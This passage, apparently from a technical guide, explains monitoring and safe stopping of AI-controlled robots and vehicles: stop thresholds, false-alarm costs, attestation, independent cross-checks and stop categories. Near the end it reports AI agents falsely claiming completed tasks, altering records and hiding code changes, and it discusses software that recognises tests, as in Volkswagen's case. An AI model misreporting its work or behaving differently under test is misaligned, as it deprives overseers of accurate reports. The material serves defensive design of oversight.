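Voting also makes sense only among monitors that check the same thing. Ferrando's two monitors enforced different rules, so requiring both to agree before blocking a request would have let four of the six unsafe requests through.

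### When a stop is worth its cost

Whether 864 false stops a day are too many depends on what a stop costs and what it prevents. Let P be the probability that the robot is faulty, given everything the monitor has received. C_false is the cost of stopping a healthy robot and C_missed the cost of letting a faulty one continue. Stopping costs (1 − P) · C_false on average, and continuing costs P · C_missed. Stopping is cheaper when

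P · C_missed > (1 − P) · C_false

which rearranges to

P > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false stop costs 50 dollars in staff time and late parcels, and a missed fault costs 10,000 dollars on average, the monitor should stop a robot when the probability of a fault exceeds 50 ÷ 10,050, or about 0.5%. It should therefore stop even a robot that is 99% likely to be healthy. Only 0.11% of the one-in-a-million monitor's stops are justified, which is below this threshold. Its false stops cost 864 × 50 = 43,200 dollars a day, while its justified stops prevent an average of 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 dollars of harm. It would break even at 190 false stops a day.

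The result depends heavily on the cost of a missed fault. NHTSA uses about 14.1 million dollars per death in its estimate of the cost of drunk driving. If every missed fault killed someone, the threshold would fall to about one in 280,000, and the company should accept all 864 false stops. The assumed 10,000 dollars corresponds to one death in about 1,400 missed faults, ignoring injuries and damage. Nobody running a new fleet knows that rate well. The company pays for the false stops, while a pedestrian suffers most of the harm from a missed fault, so a company that counts only its own expenses will set the threshold too high.

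The rule makes two simplifying assumptions that favour stopping: that a stop prevents all the harm from the fault, and that it creates no new danger. The second is untrue of a robot halfway across a road or a car in a traffic lane.

The monitor also has to output P, but most detectors output a score that isn't a probability, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. To convert such a score to P, engineers need to know how often it occurs in faulty and in healthy robots, and how common faults are. With one faulty report in 864 million, a score justifies a stop at these costs only if it is about 4.3 million times as likely to come from a faulty robot as from a healthy one. The monitor in the example reaches a ratio of only 950,000 (0.95 ÷ 0.000001), so its alarm doesn't justify a stop.

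### Milder responses at lower thresholds

A monitor that can only stop the robot or do nothing wastes weak evidence. Warning a person, slowing the robot or restricting what it may do costs less than a stop, so each is worthwhile at a lower probability of a fault. The figures in this table are invented for illustration, with a missed fault again costing 10,000 dollars:

| Response | What the robot does | Cost if it is healthy | Harm prevented if it is faulty | Use above a fault probability of |
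|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Drives on while a person checks it | $1 | 20% | 0.05% |
| Slow | Drives at no more than 0.5 m/s | $5 | 50% | 0.13% |
| Restrict | Also keeps its lid locked and starts no road crossing | $15 | 80% | 0.33% |
| Stop | Stands still | $50 | 100% | 1.7% |

Each threshold compares a response with the next milder one. Moving from a response that costs c₁ and prevents a share s₁ of the harm to one that costs c₂ and prevents s₂ is worthwhile when

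P / (1 − P) > (c₂ − c₁) / [(s₂ − s₁) · C_missed]

For the step from restricting to stopping, this gives 35 ÷ (0.2 × 10,000) = 0.0175, or a probability of about 1.7%. This is higher than the 0.5% threshold for a stop without the milder responses, because restricting the robot already prevents most of the harm, leaving less for a stop to prevent. For the one-in-a-million monitor, where the probability is 0.11%, the right response is a warning.

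Slowing down also reduces how far a robot travels while the monitor waits for more evidence. A robot that slows to 0.5 m/s at the first alarm travels only 1 m during the next two reports, instead of 3 m at 1.5 m/s. The company can therefore slow a robot at the first alarm and stop it at the third. But a fault may disappear at low speed, for instance if a wheel wobbles only above 1 m/s, so the monitor should not treat a minute without alarms at 0.5 m/s as proof that the robot works properly at full speed.

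NHTSA is also looking at milder responses, and is developing and testing dashboard warnings for alcohol impairment. It thinks that keeping a car from moving would probably work if the system detects alcohol before the trip starts, but that choosing a response is harder once the car is moving.

### When one mistake stops the whole fleet

The calculations so far treat false stops as scattered across the fleet, but a mistake in the specification causes many at once. When the company raises the robots' speed limit but forgets to update the monitor, as in the earlier example, requiring repeated alarms before a stop does not help, because the robots keep exceeding the old limit. Voting does not help either if all the monitors use the same specification.

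In October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to cars in a limited early-access programme for its driver-assistance system, then uninstalled it after reports that the automatic emergency brakes had come on by mistake (Claims Journal, 2021). Tesla recalled 11,704 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* attributes the fault to a software communication error that occurred only after a certain sequence of events. Defects of this kind are easy to miss in testing. Because the release was limited, Tesla's other cars never received the update.

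An outside event can also make many devices stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. The robotaxi company Waymo operated about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and some of them stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but also sent a spike of requests for confirmation. This created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had adopted the rule for requesting confirmation out of caution during its early deployment, and the rule had worked during smaller power cuts.

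The San Francisco incident shows that a precaution can work well for one vehicle at a time but fail when hundreds need it at once. It was not strictly a false stop, because no monitor had tripped. Axios points out that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency vehicles.

Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad specification. The delivery company might send a new one to 100 robots for a day, then to 1,000, then to the rest. If a defect has a 3% chance of stopping any given robot on a given day, the chance that at least one of the first 100 stops is

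1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Those 100 robots should cover every hardware version and several cities, because a defect that depends on steep streets will not appear in a flat town. Adding more robots to the first stage in June will not reveal a defect that depends on frost.

The company can also limit how many robots the monitor may stop in one minute. At 864 false stops a day, the fleet averages 0.6 a minute, so twenty in one minute almost certainly have a common cause. Once the count reaches twenty, the monitor could call a person and put any further robots into the restricted mode instead of stopping them.

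This limit is dangerous if the robots share a real fault. A faulty software update that makes 3,000 robots speed looks very similar to a faulty specification that makes 3,000 healthy robots appear to speed, so the limit would hold back stops that are needed. An intruder could also use up the allowance by triggering twenty harmless stops first. The limit should therefore never hold back stops triggered by the hard limits on the robot itself, such as the distance to an obstacle. Timing may help the person on duty tell the two cases apart. If the trips began minutes after a change to the specification, and the robots' software did not change, the obvious first step is to restore the old specification. If the software changed, stopping the robots is safer.

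### Trial running and the rule of three

Before letting a monitor stop robots, the company can run it on live reports and have it only record when it would have stopped one. People then review each record and decide whether the stop would have been justified. Because the monitor doesn't stop any robots during this trial, its errors take up only the reviewers' time.

A trial without any false trip does not prove a rate of zero. If false trips occur independently at an average rate of λ per device-hour, the probability of none in n device-hours is

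e^(−λn)

If false trips occur at a constant average rate of λ per device-hour, the probability of seeing none in n device-hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one false trip. Statisticians use this *rule of three* to put the rate below 3/n at 95% confidence after n hours without an event. If devices run for a total of 30,000 hours without a false trip, the rule supports a rate below one in 10,000 hours.

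That rate still produces many false stops in a large fleet. The 10,000 robots run for a total of 240,000 device-hours a day, so one false stop per 10,000 device-hours means 24 a day. To support a claim of fewer than one a day, the company needs 720,000 device-hours without a false trip. One false trip during the trial changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which raises the requirement for the same claim to nearly 1.14 million device-hours.

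The whole fleet completes 30,000 device-hours in three hours, but three hours on a dry afternoon are poor evidence because all the robots share the same weather and software, so their errors are not independent. Running a hundred robots for twelve and a half days provides the same number of hours and a much better sample of conditions. The result still holds only for the version tested, so the count of device-hours has to restart after any change to the monitor, the specification or the robots' software.

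By the same rule, a perfect score on a small test is only weak evidence of a low miss rate. Korkmaz and colleagues' detector caught all 24 attacks, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12%. To support the 95% detection rate assumed for the delivery robots, the company would need to test about 60 faults and miss none. At one real fault a day that would take two months, so engineers would have to cause most of the faults deliberately, and these may be easier to detect than natural ones.

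A trial of this kind cannot measure the effects of the stops themselves. If a stopped robot blocks a narrow pavement, the robots behind it may brake hard, produce unusual readings and be shut down too. To measure these effects, the company has to let the monitor stop robots in a small part of the fleet.

### What people do after many false stops

People decide whether to leave an automatic stop switched on and what to do after it trips. Some people disable their smoke alarms, for example. Ionisation alarms react to the fine particles from cooking, so they give more false alarms than photoelectric ones. The University of Washington's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008) describes a study of more than 750 households. Nine months after installation, 20% of the ionisation alarms did not work, compared with 5% of the photoelectric alarms, most commonly because someone had removed or disconnected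 the battery. *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* found a similar gap after six months. Homes with ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms, and residents had disconnected 19% of the ionisation alarms, compared with 4% of the photoelectric ones.

The longest of these studies found a smaller difference. In *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, Yang, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned types of alarm to homes in rural Iowa and tested 628 of the alarms nearest the kitchen after 42 months. By then, 80% of the ionisation alarms still worked, compared with 86% of the photoelectric ones. Alarms that had recently given false alarms had about half the odds of still working. This is weaker evidence of cause, because the researchers did not assign false alarms at random, and smokers' homes, for instance,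 had more of them.

Hospital staff can't easily remove a monitor's battery, so the usual concern there is *alarm fatigue*, in which people exposed to many needless alarms respond late or not at all. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The researchers then estimated how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, according to how many needless alarms the same patient's monitors had produced in the previous two hours:

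| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill each patient was, either of which might explain part of the delay. In a later study, the same group found no link between response times and needless alarms in the previous two hours, although nurses responded more slowly as their shift went on. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the group works, also reports that nurses reached the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. The nurses seem to judge fairly well which alarms are urgent, using what they know about the patient.

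*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms in 11 seconds and less serious ones in 132 seconds. Adding one second to the response took 128 extra alarms an hour for the most serious alarms, but fewer than five for less serious ones. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false. About 85% of all alarms were technical, mostly from presumed sensor faults such as loose electrodes.

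The evidence that people disable troublesome alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that a burst of false alarms slows their response to an emergency. For the delivery fleet, the Swedish results suggest making different kinds of message easy to tell apart. A warning that a bearing may be worn should not look or sound like a report that a robot has stopped in a road, and reports of failed sensors should have their own category.

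Operators can respond to false stops by weakening or bypassing the monitor. One way is to raise a threshold. The earlier limit of 0.6 A on unexplained motor current caught a worn bearing that added 0.8 A. If soft tyres keep causing false stops and an operator raises the limit to 0.9 A, the false stops end, but the monitor no longer detects the bearing. Operators can also switch the monitor off for one robot "until it is fixed", or press "resume" without looking at the camera image.

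Nurses also often respond ineffectively to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study in intensive care, counted a response as ineffective if nurses silenced, ignored or switched off an alarm without investigating the cause, or responded late. The share of ineffective responses fell only from 61% to 53% after the nurses received a manual on handling alarms.

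A person who clears the fleet's stops would see about 910 stops for every real fault. Pressing "resume" each time would be right 99.9% of the time, but the monitor would then protect nobody, because that person would restart the faulty robot too. The company can check its logs for this habit. If staff clear most stops within five seconds, they are not investigating them, and reducing the number of false stops will help more than reminding staff again to be careful.

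## Checking that the device reports truthfully

A monitor that relies on the robot's own numbers cannot detect that a robot reporting 1.4 m/s is moving at 1.9 m/s if the rest of the report fits the false speed. A false report like this can come from four sources, and each needs a different defence.

| Source of the false report | Example | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | The wheel sensor misses a quarter of its pulses | A second sensor of a different kind | Proof of which software is running, because nobody has changed the software |
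| Altered software | An intruder replaces the program that writes the reports | Proof of which software is running, and a separate sensor | A signature that the altered software can request |
| Maker with an interest in the result | The maker pays a penalty for each speeding robot, so its software reports lower speeds | Measurements in normal use by someone independent of the maker | Proof of which software is running, because the approved software is the misleading one |
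| AI that writes its own account | The AI writes "handed to the recipient" after leaving the parcel on the step | Records that the AI cannot write, such as those of the lid switch | Asking the AI again |

### What a signature proves

Each robot can hold a secret number, its private key, and use it to compute a *digital signature* for every report. The server checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the report on its way to the server, or sends a report in the robot's name without the private key. The signed text should include the time and a running number, because otherwise an intruder could record a valid report and send it again later.

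The signature proves who sent the report, but not that the report is true. If the wheel sensor misses a quarter of its pulses, the robot signs a report that gives its speed as 1.4 m/s, which is too low, and the server accepts it. Keeping the key in a separate chip stops an intruder from copying it, but altered software can still pass a false report to the chip, which signs whatever it receives.

Giving the wheel sensor its own key is better, because the sensor can then sign each reading before the robot's main computer receives it. Altered software on that computer can then withhold a reading but cannot change it, and the monitor can treat a withheld reading like any other missing report. A broken sensor will still sign incorrect readings.

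### One attestation exchange, step by step

*Remote attestation* gives another machine cryptographic evidence of the software that a device is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define three roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* checks that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the result to make a decision. In the delivery fleet, the robot is the attester and a security server is the verifier. The monitor is the relying party, and it accepts a robot's reports only if the robot's software has passed the server's check.

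Engineers have to isolate the component that measures the software from the software itself. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the software could also control the measurement. In the robot, the measuring component might be a security chip together with start-up code in read-only memory. An exchange could then go as follows:

1. When the robot starts, the read-only code computes a *hash* of the next program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. That program measures the operating system in the same way, and the operating system measures the AI's program and model file. The chip stores all the hashes.
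2. The security server sends a challenge called a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the nonce together, and the robot returns them with the signature.
4. The security server checks that the signature comes from a chip the maker has vouched for, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the hashes match those of an approved version, say 4.2.
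5. The security server sends a signed result to the monitor, which then applies the specification for version 4.2.

In symbols, the robot returns the evidence

E = (h, n, Sig(h, n))

where h is the list of hashes, n the nonce and Sig the signature. The monitor no longer has to rely on the version number in the robot's own report.

The nonce prevents an intruder from reusing old evidence. If an intruder records the robot's evidence on Monday, alters the software on Tuesday and sends Monday's evidence again, that evidence fails because it contains the wrong number.

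But the nonce proves only that the chip signed the evidence after the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may have produced the values long before signing them, for example at start-up. A robot that last restarted three weeks ago can therefore return a new signature on hashes computed during that restart.

### What a correct start-up measurement leaves open

An intruder can misuse a program without changing it, for example by exploiting a bug to make it skip a safety check. Every hash would still match, and Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026) explain in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* that standard attestation misses such attacks. Attestation can also miss changes to the code if they are brief. Cirne, Sousa and colleagues (2025) describe in *RunPBA* how an attacker could compromise a device between two measurements and erase the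 traces before the second.

Attesting more often shortens this gap. A robot that attests once an hour can run altered software for almost an hour before the next check. At 1.5 m/s, it can travel up to 5.4 km in that time.

How recent the evidence must be depends on the decision it supports. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The computer may grant it only if its own software has passed attestation, the evidence is recent enough and the decision comes in time. They measure freshness by the margin

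M = F − (t_d − t_a)

where t_a is the time the computer's evidence was produced, t_d the time of the decision and F the greatest acceptable age. In their tests, F was the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction.

Suppose the vehicle is 200 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, so F is 10 seconds. If the evidence is 9 seconds old when the request arrives and the decision takes 2 seconds, the margin is 10 − 11 = −1 second. The computer must refuse the request, even though it would answer 8 seconds before the vehicle arrives.

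Nikou and colleagues combined a driving simulator with real attestation hardware and varied the vehicle's distance, its speed and the age of the evidence. The hardware met the requirements in three quarters of the range they examined, and every refusal was for stale evidence. This is partly because their choice of F makes every late decision count as stale too. Still, operators can shorten the interval between attestations without new hardware.

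The company also can't tell from a hash how a learned model will behave. The same model file may set a speed of 1.4 m/s on a busy pavement and 1.9 m/s on an empty one, with an identical hash in both places. If training rewarded quick deliveries, the robot can speed while running genuine software. Attestation confirms that the model on the robot is the one the company tested, but the company still needs tests and monitoring to learn how that model behaves. If the model keeps training on the robot, its hash changes and there is no approved value to compare it with.

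### Attesting a program while it runs

*Run-time attestation* adds evidence of what a program did after it started. In the most common form, control-flow attestation, the verifier again sends a challenge. A protected component in the device then records the path the program takes through its instructions and signs the record together with the challenge and a measurement of the program. The verifier checks whether the correct program could have taken that path.

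*ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) describes a medical syringe pump whose program repeats a motor step 68 times for a dose of 0.010 ml and 75 times for 0.011 ml. If a nurse requests 0.010 ml and the record shows 75 repetitions, the verifier can flag the difference. A hash taken at start-up would be the same in both cases.

A compromised device might not send the record. Some designs therefore use protected hardware to deliver it, and can shut down or reset the device if the verifier rejects the record. One such design paused the program until the verifier confirmed each delivery, which made four test programs, including one that controlled a small rover's motors, take 49–71% longer. Lengert and colleagues later let the program continue while the record is being sent, which cut the increase to 15.5–22.6% in their larger configuration. Both figures exclude the overhead of recording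 the path.

The recording can add almost no overhead or make a program run several times slower. *Tiny-CFA* (2020), a design for very small chips, made programs slower and about 80% larger.

| Design | Program tested | Increase in run time |
|---|---|---|
| *Tiny-CFA* | Three small sensing and control programs | About 2–50% |
| ENOLA | Syringe pump, moving the syringe | 1.3% |
| ENOLA | Syringe pump, entering the dose | 67.9% |
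| ENOLA | Standard benchmark programs | 279–432% on average, depending on the settings |
| RunPBA | Two benchmark suites | 1.1% and 4.7% on average |

Suppose the robot's motor controller repeats its work every 10 milliseconds and takes 5 milliseconds each time. A 1.3% increase in that time would be harmless, but a 279% increase would raise it to about 19 milliseconds, and the controller could no longer keep up. RunPBA adds little running time because it uses a protection feature built into the processor, but when Cirne and colleagues wrote, only two processor models in Arm's Cortex-M family had that feature.

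The records also take up bandwidth. Armanuzzaman and colleagues reduced the average evidence per benchmark run to 397 bytes, compared with 21,009 bytes for an earlier design. If each robot attached one such record to every 200-byte status report, the fleet's 173 gigabytes a day would grow to about 516 gigabytes with the smaller records and 18 terabytes with the larger ones.

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code. ENOLA, which uses this method, does not cover attacks that change only data, such as the stored speed limit, because the program can still follow a permitted path with the wrong number. A typical neural network is hard to check this way even without an attack. It carries out the same sequence of multiplications whether the result is 1.4 or 1.9 m/s, so the recorded path hardly differs. Control-flow attestation is therefore more useful for the conventional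 program that controls the motors than for the model that chooses the speed.

### Evidence the AI does not produce

Attestation cannot detect a broken sensor or a maker's misleading software, so the company also needs measurements independent of the system that produces the report. The most direct source is a separate speed sensor wired to its own chip. It works everywhere the robot goes and can send readings to the monitor within milliseconds.

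An external camera is independent of everything inside the robot. If the company paints two marks 10 m apart outside the depot, a robot takes 5.3 seconds to pass between them at 1.9 m/s and 7.1 seconds at 1.4 m/s. An ordinary video camera can easily measure that difference, but the measurement provides no evidence about the robot's speed elsewhere.

Network records from the depot's router are independent of the robot too, but they show only which addresses it contacts and how much data it sends, not how fast it moves.

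A power meter at the battery can reveal motor or processor activity that the robot does not report. In *Multi-Layer Telemetry Correlation*, Singh (2026) proposes comparing eight signals, including power, temperature and processor activity, because an intruder would find it harder to make all of them look normal than just one. In a simulation, the method detected hidden cryptocurrency mining with an AUC of 0.957, slightly higher than an isolation forest's 0.944. Both it and the other methods tested were poor at detecting malware that only sends small network messages. Singh has not yet tested the method on real hardware.

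Neighbouring devices can also check one another. In *GrandDetAuto* (2019), vehicles exchange satellite positions along with attestation reports on the software that handled those positions. A vehicle that receives suspect data can send a complaint containing the data, the report and the sender's identity. Delivery robots could similarly measure one another's speed as they pass. But a compromised robot could send false complaints about healthy ones, so a single complaint should trigger a check rather than a stop. The method also does not work when a robot has no others nearby.

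### A cross-check with error margins

Suppose a robot carrying a parcel reports a steady 1.4 m/s on a level, straight pavement. Over one minute, the monitor compares this speed with readings from two other sources. A separate satellite receiver with its own radio gives the robot's position, and a power meter, corrected for motor losses, gives the power delivered to the wheels.

The receiver's positions at the beginning and end of the minute are 114 m apart. Each may be wrong by up to 3 m, so the true distance is between 108 and 120 m, and the speed is

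(114 ± 6) / 60 = 1.8 to 2.0 m/s

Speed is power divided by force. The wheel power is 76 W, give or take 2 W. The company knows from earlier drives that this robot needs a force of 36 to 44 newtons on level ground with its present load. Its speed must therefore be between 74 ÷ 44 ≈ 1.7 m/s and 78 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.2 m/s.

| Source | Measurement | Speed it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's report | 1.4 m/s, ± 0.05 | 1.35–1.45 m/s |
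| Satellite position | 114 m in 60 s, ± 6 m | 1.8–2.0 m/s |
| Wheel power | 76 W ± 2 W, with a force of 40 ± 4 N | 1.7–2.2 m/s |

The two independent ranges overlap, and the reported speed is well outside both. Even the lowest speed within both ranges, 1.8 m/s, exceeds the limit of 1.5 m/s, which is a good reason for the monitor to stop the robot.

The minute matters because position errors do not grow with time, while the distance does. Over 10 seconds, the receiver would give 19 ± 6 m, or 1.3 to 2.5 m/s, which is compatible with the report. To detect a difference Δv between the true and reported speeds, the monitor needs at least

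T = 2e / (Δv − δ)

where e is the error of one position and δ the normal error of the reported speed. Here T is 6 ÷ (0.5 − 0.05), or about 13 seconds. This check is therefore too slow to protect the person in front of the robot, who depends on the fast local sensors. It can, however, find a robot that has been under-reporting its speed all morning.

Each source can also mislead by itself. If the robot and its load weigh 60 kg, a 2% slope adds about 12 newtons of resistance, so a robot climbing it at a true 1.4 m/s can draw the same 76 W. The monitor therefore needs the slope from a map. Tall buildings can reflect satellite signals and shift a position by much more than 3 m, which would make a truthful robot fail the check. To avoid false stops, the monitor might slow the robot when one source contradicts the report and stop it when both do. On a winding route, the straight line between two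 positions is shorter than the distance travelled, so the calculation understates the speed and may miss speeding.

The cross-check shows that a report is wrong but not why, and attestation can help find the cause. If the robot has just restarted and passed a fresh attestation, a broken wheel sensor becomes more likely than altered software. If the robot fails the attestation, the company should check other robots for the same alteration.

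### When the sources share a processor or a supplier

The check above is far less useful if all three measurements pass through the robot's main computer. Software that can falsify the speed can also adjust the position and power to match. The three measurements then agree, which makes the false report more convincing than a single number would be.

Separate chips are not enough if one supplier wrote the software for all of them. The same programming error may affect each one, and a supplier that benefits from low speed readings could program every sensor to report them. At least one source of readings should come from a different company and have its own chip, key and connection to the monitor. An external camera that the delivery company runs itself meets this condition.

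Calibration can also make sources dependent on each other. Suppose engineers calculate the force needed to move the robot on level ground by dividing wheel power by the robot's reported speed. If the wheel sensor already reads a quarter too low, the calculated force will be a third too high. Speed estimated from the power meter will then also be a quarter too low, and will appear to confirm the sensor's reading. The engineers should instead calibrate using a measured distance and a stopwatch.

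### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A maker can also build a device that behaves well only during a test. According to the US Department of Justice, people at Volkswagen realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers. The company's engineers then wrote software to recognise whether a car was driving on a road or undergoing a standard emissions test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can run without moving forward.

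The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in Volkswagen cars turned on full emissions controls only during the official test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Repeating the test would not have revealed this, no matter how accurate the instruments were.

Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 on the road and on a dynamometer, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The results puzzled regulators enough that they investigated. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they demanded an explanation,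 and that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests.

On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation alleging that four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software for cheating emissions tests, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felony counts and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

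Remote attestation would not have exposed Volkswagen's scheme, because the cars were running the software the company had installed, and its hash would have matched the company's reference value. Inspecting the software might have helped, but only if the inspectors had known what to look for. The road measurements worked without any knowledge of the software.

The Volkswagen case concerns emissions tests, not status reports, but the delivery company faces a similar risk if it always checks its robots on the same marked track, because their software could recognise the track from its position or markings. Keeping the test secret would help only for a while, since software can get better at recognising tests, as Volkswagen's did in 2014 according to DieselNet's summary of the US charges. The company should measure the robots on ordinary deliveries, at times the maker does not know in advance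 and with instruments the maker did not supply.

### The AI's own account of what it did

A robot controlled by a language model can also report in words, such as "Parcel handed to the recipient at 14:03." The model generates this sentence as it generates any other text, so it may not match the record of the lid switch.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks (Fortune, 2026). According to the summary in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 described the model skipping easy checks and presenting guesses as facts in internal use. In simulated deployments, Anthropic also found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These findings show that false accounts occur, but they do not provide an error rate for robots.

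The monitored AI should therefore never be the source of a report that can prevent or end a stop. Such reports should come from sensors and conventional programs that the AI cannot alter, for the same reason that the stop circuit has to be separate from the AI. For the delivery robot, such reports include its speed, position, distance from the nearest person, lid and brake status, and software version, as well as any confirmation that it has stopped, that a fault is gone or that a delivery is complete.

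The monitor should give no weight to the AI's report that everything is fine, but it should treat a report of a possible problem as a reason for caution. If the AI writes that it may have hit something, the robot should slow down and a person should check, even if the sensors recorded nothing. Conflicts between the AI's account and the sensors are also worth investigating. For example, if the AI reports a handover at 14:03 but the sensors show that the lid stayed closed until 14:20, comparing the two records suggests that the AI's report was wrong, which neither record would show alone.

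### Why the robot's own reports are still needed

A company that measures a quantity independently has little need for the robot's own report of it. For example, once the monitor receives speed from a separate sensor, it can enforce the limit without the AI's figure. Replacing the whole status report with independent measurements is much harder because of cost, coverage and privacy.

A separate tracker with its own receiver, chip and radio might cost 60 dollars, or 600,000 dollars for the fleet, before data charges. Duplicating every sensor would cost far more. Some information exists only inside the robot, such as the battery's temperature or the distance the AI calculated to a child in a dark coat, so an external camera cannot measure it. Cameras along every route would also film everyone on the pavement, even though the number being checked does not identify anyone.

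Attestation can also compromise privacy. Birkholz and colleagues warn that its evidence can reveal a great deal about a device's internal state and possibly its users, and that an attacker who knows a device runs weak firmware can target it more effectively. The robot should therefore send this evidence only to a verifier the company trusts.

The company can reduce these costs by keeping the robot's own reports and independently checking a random sample. Suppose staff measure the speed of 100 randomly chosen robots each day. If misleading software from the maker makes 500 of the 10,000 robots under-report their speed, the chance that the first day's sample contains at least one of them is

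1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The same sample is a poor way to detect a single broken sensor. Each robot has a 1% chance of being selected each day, so after 69 days there is still an even chance that nobody has checked it. Every robot therefore needs a cheap second sensor to detect such faults. The sample is better suited to detecting misleading software that affects many robots.

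## Bringing the device to a safe stop

Once the monitor has tripped, the device still has to reach its safe state. Cutting the power is the simplest way, and it works well for a robot vacuum cleaner. But a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A drone that loses power 30 m up hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at nearly 90 km/h, ignoring air resistance. A car that loses power may come to rest in a traffic lane. In discussing technology that stops impaired drivers, NHTSA warns that halting a car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences".

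The safe state can also change from one minute to the next. A delivery robot is safe standing on a wide pavement but not on a tram track, so the company has to decide in advance what "stop" means in each kind of place. On a track or a road crossing, it usually means moving clear before stopping.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot arms. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In a category 1 stop, it uses power to halt under control, then loses power once it is still. In a category 2 stop, it also halts under control but stays powered.

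Category 0 is often not the fastest way to stop. As Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains, a motor without power coasts to a stop, and outside forces affect how long that takes. Suppose the delivery robot weighs 60 kg and meets 40 newtons of resistance on level ground, as in the earlier cross-check. Without brakes, it would coast 1.7 m from 1.5 m/s. On a downhill slope steeper than about 7%, it would not stop.

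When a robot arm makes a category 0 stop, each joint may brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to *Glossaries*, part of a robot manual. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. ABB's IRC5 robot controller carries out a category 1 stop by braking with the motors and removing the power after about a second, as its manual describes under *Protective stop and emergency stop*. This time limit prevents the arm from staying powered for long if braking fails.

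Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* leaves the choice to a risk assessment of the particular machine. For four AI-controlled devices, a reasonable first choice would be:

| Device | Category | How it stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot with spring-applied brakes | 0 | The motors lose power, and so do the magnets that hold the brakes open | The brakes close even if every computer in the robot has failed |
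| Two-legged robot | 1 | It crouches or sits down, then loses power | It would fall from a standing position |
| Drone | 1 | It lands, then loses power | It would drop |
| Car | 1 | It pulls over and brakes, then loses power to the drive | It needs steering and brakes until it is out of traffic |

A Category 2 stop would let the two-legged robot stay on its feet, but its motors would still have power, so a fault could set them moving again. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out this type of stop for shutdown in dangerous situations. Category 2 is better suited to a pause while someone checks a minor warning.

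The categories describe how a machine stops moving but don't specify where it should stop. A category 1 stop can brake a car smoothly to a halt in the fast lane and still meet the definition, so the company's own specification has to include the instruction to pull over.

### The time budget

A stop prevents harm only if it is complete before the harm occurs. The monitor has to detect the deviation, the messages have to travel, something has to decide, and the brakes have to act:

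t_detect + t_communicate + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

Suppose a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s develops a fault just after sending a report, and the server waits for three alarms in a row. Detection then takes 3 seconds. The network and the stop command take another 0.5 seconds, including the decision, and braking takes 0.5 seconds. The robot moves at full speed for 3.5 seconds and at half that speed, on average, while braking, so it travels

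1.5 × 3.5 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 5.6 m

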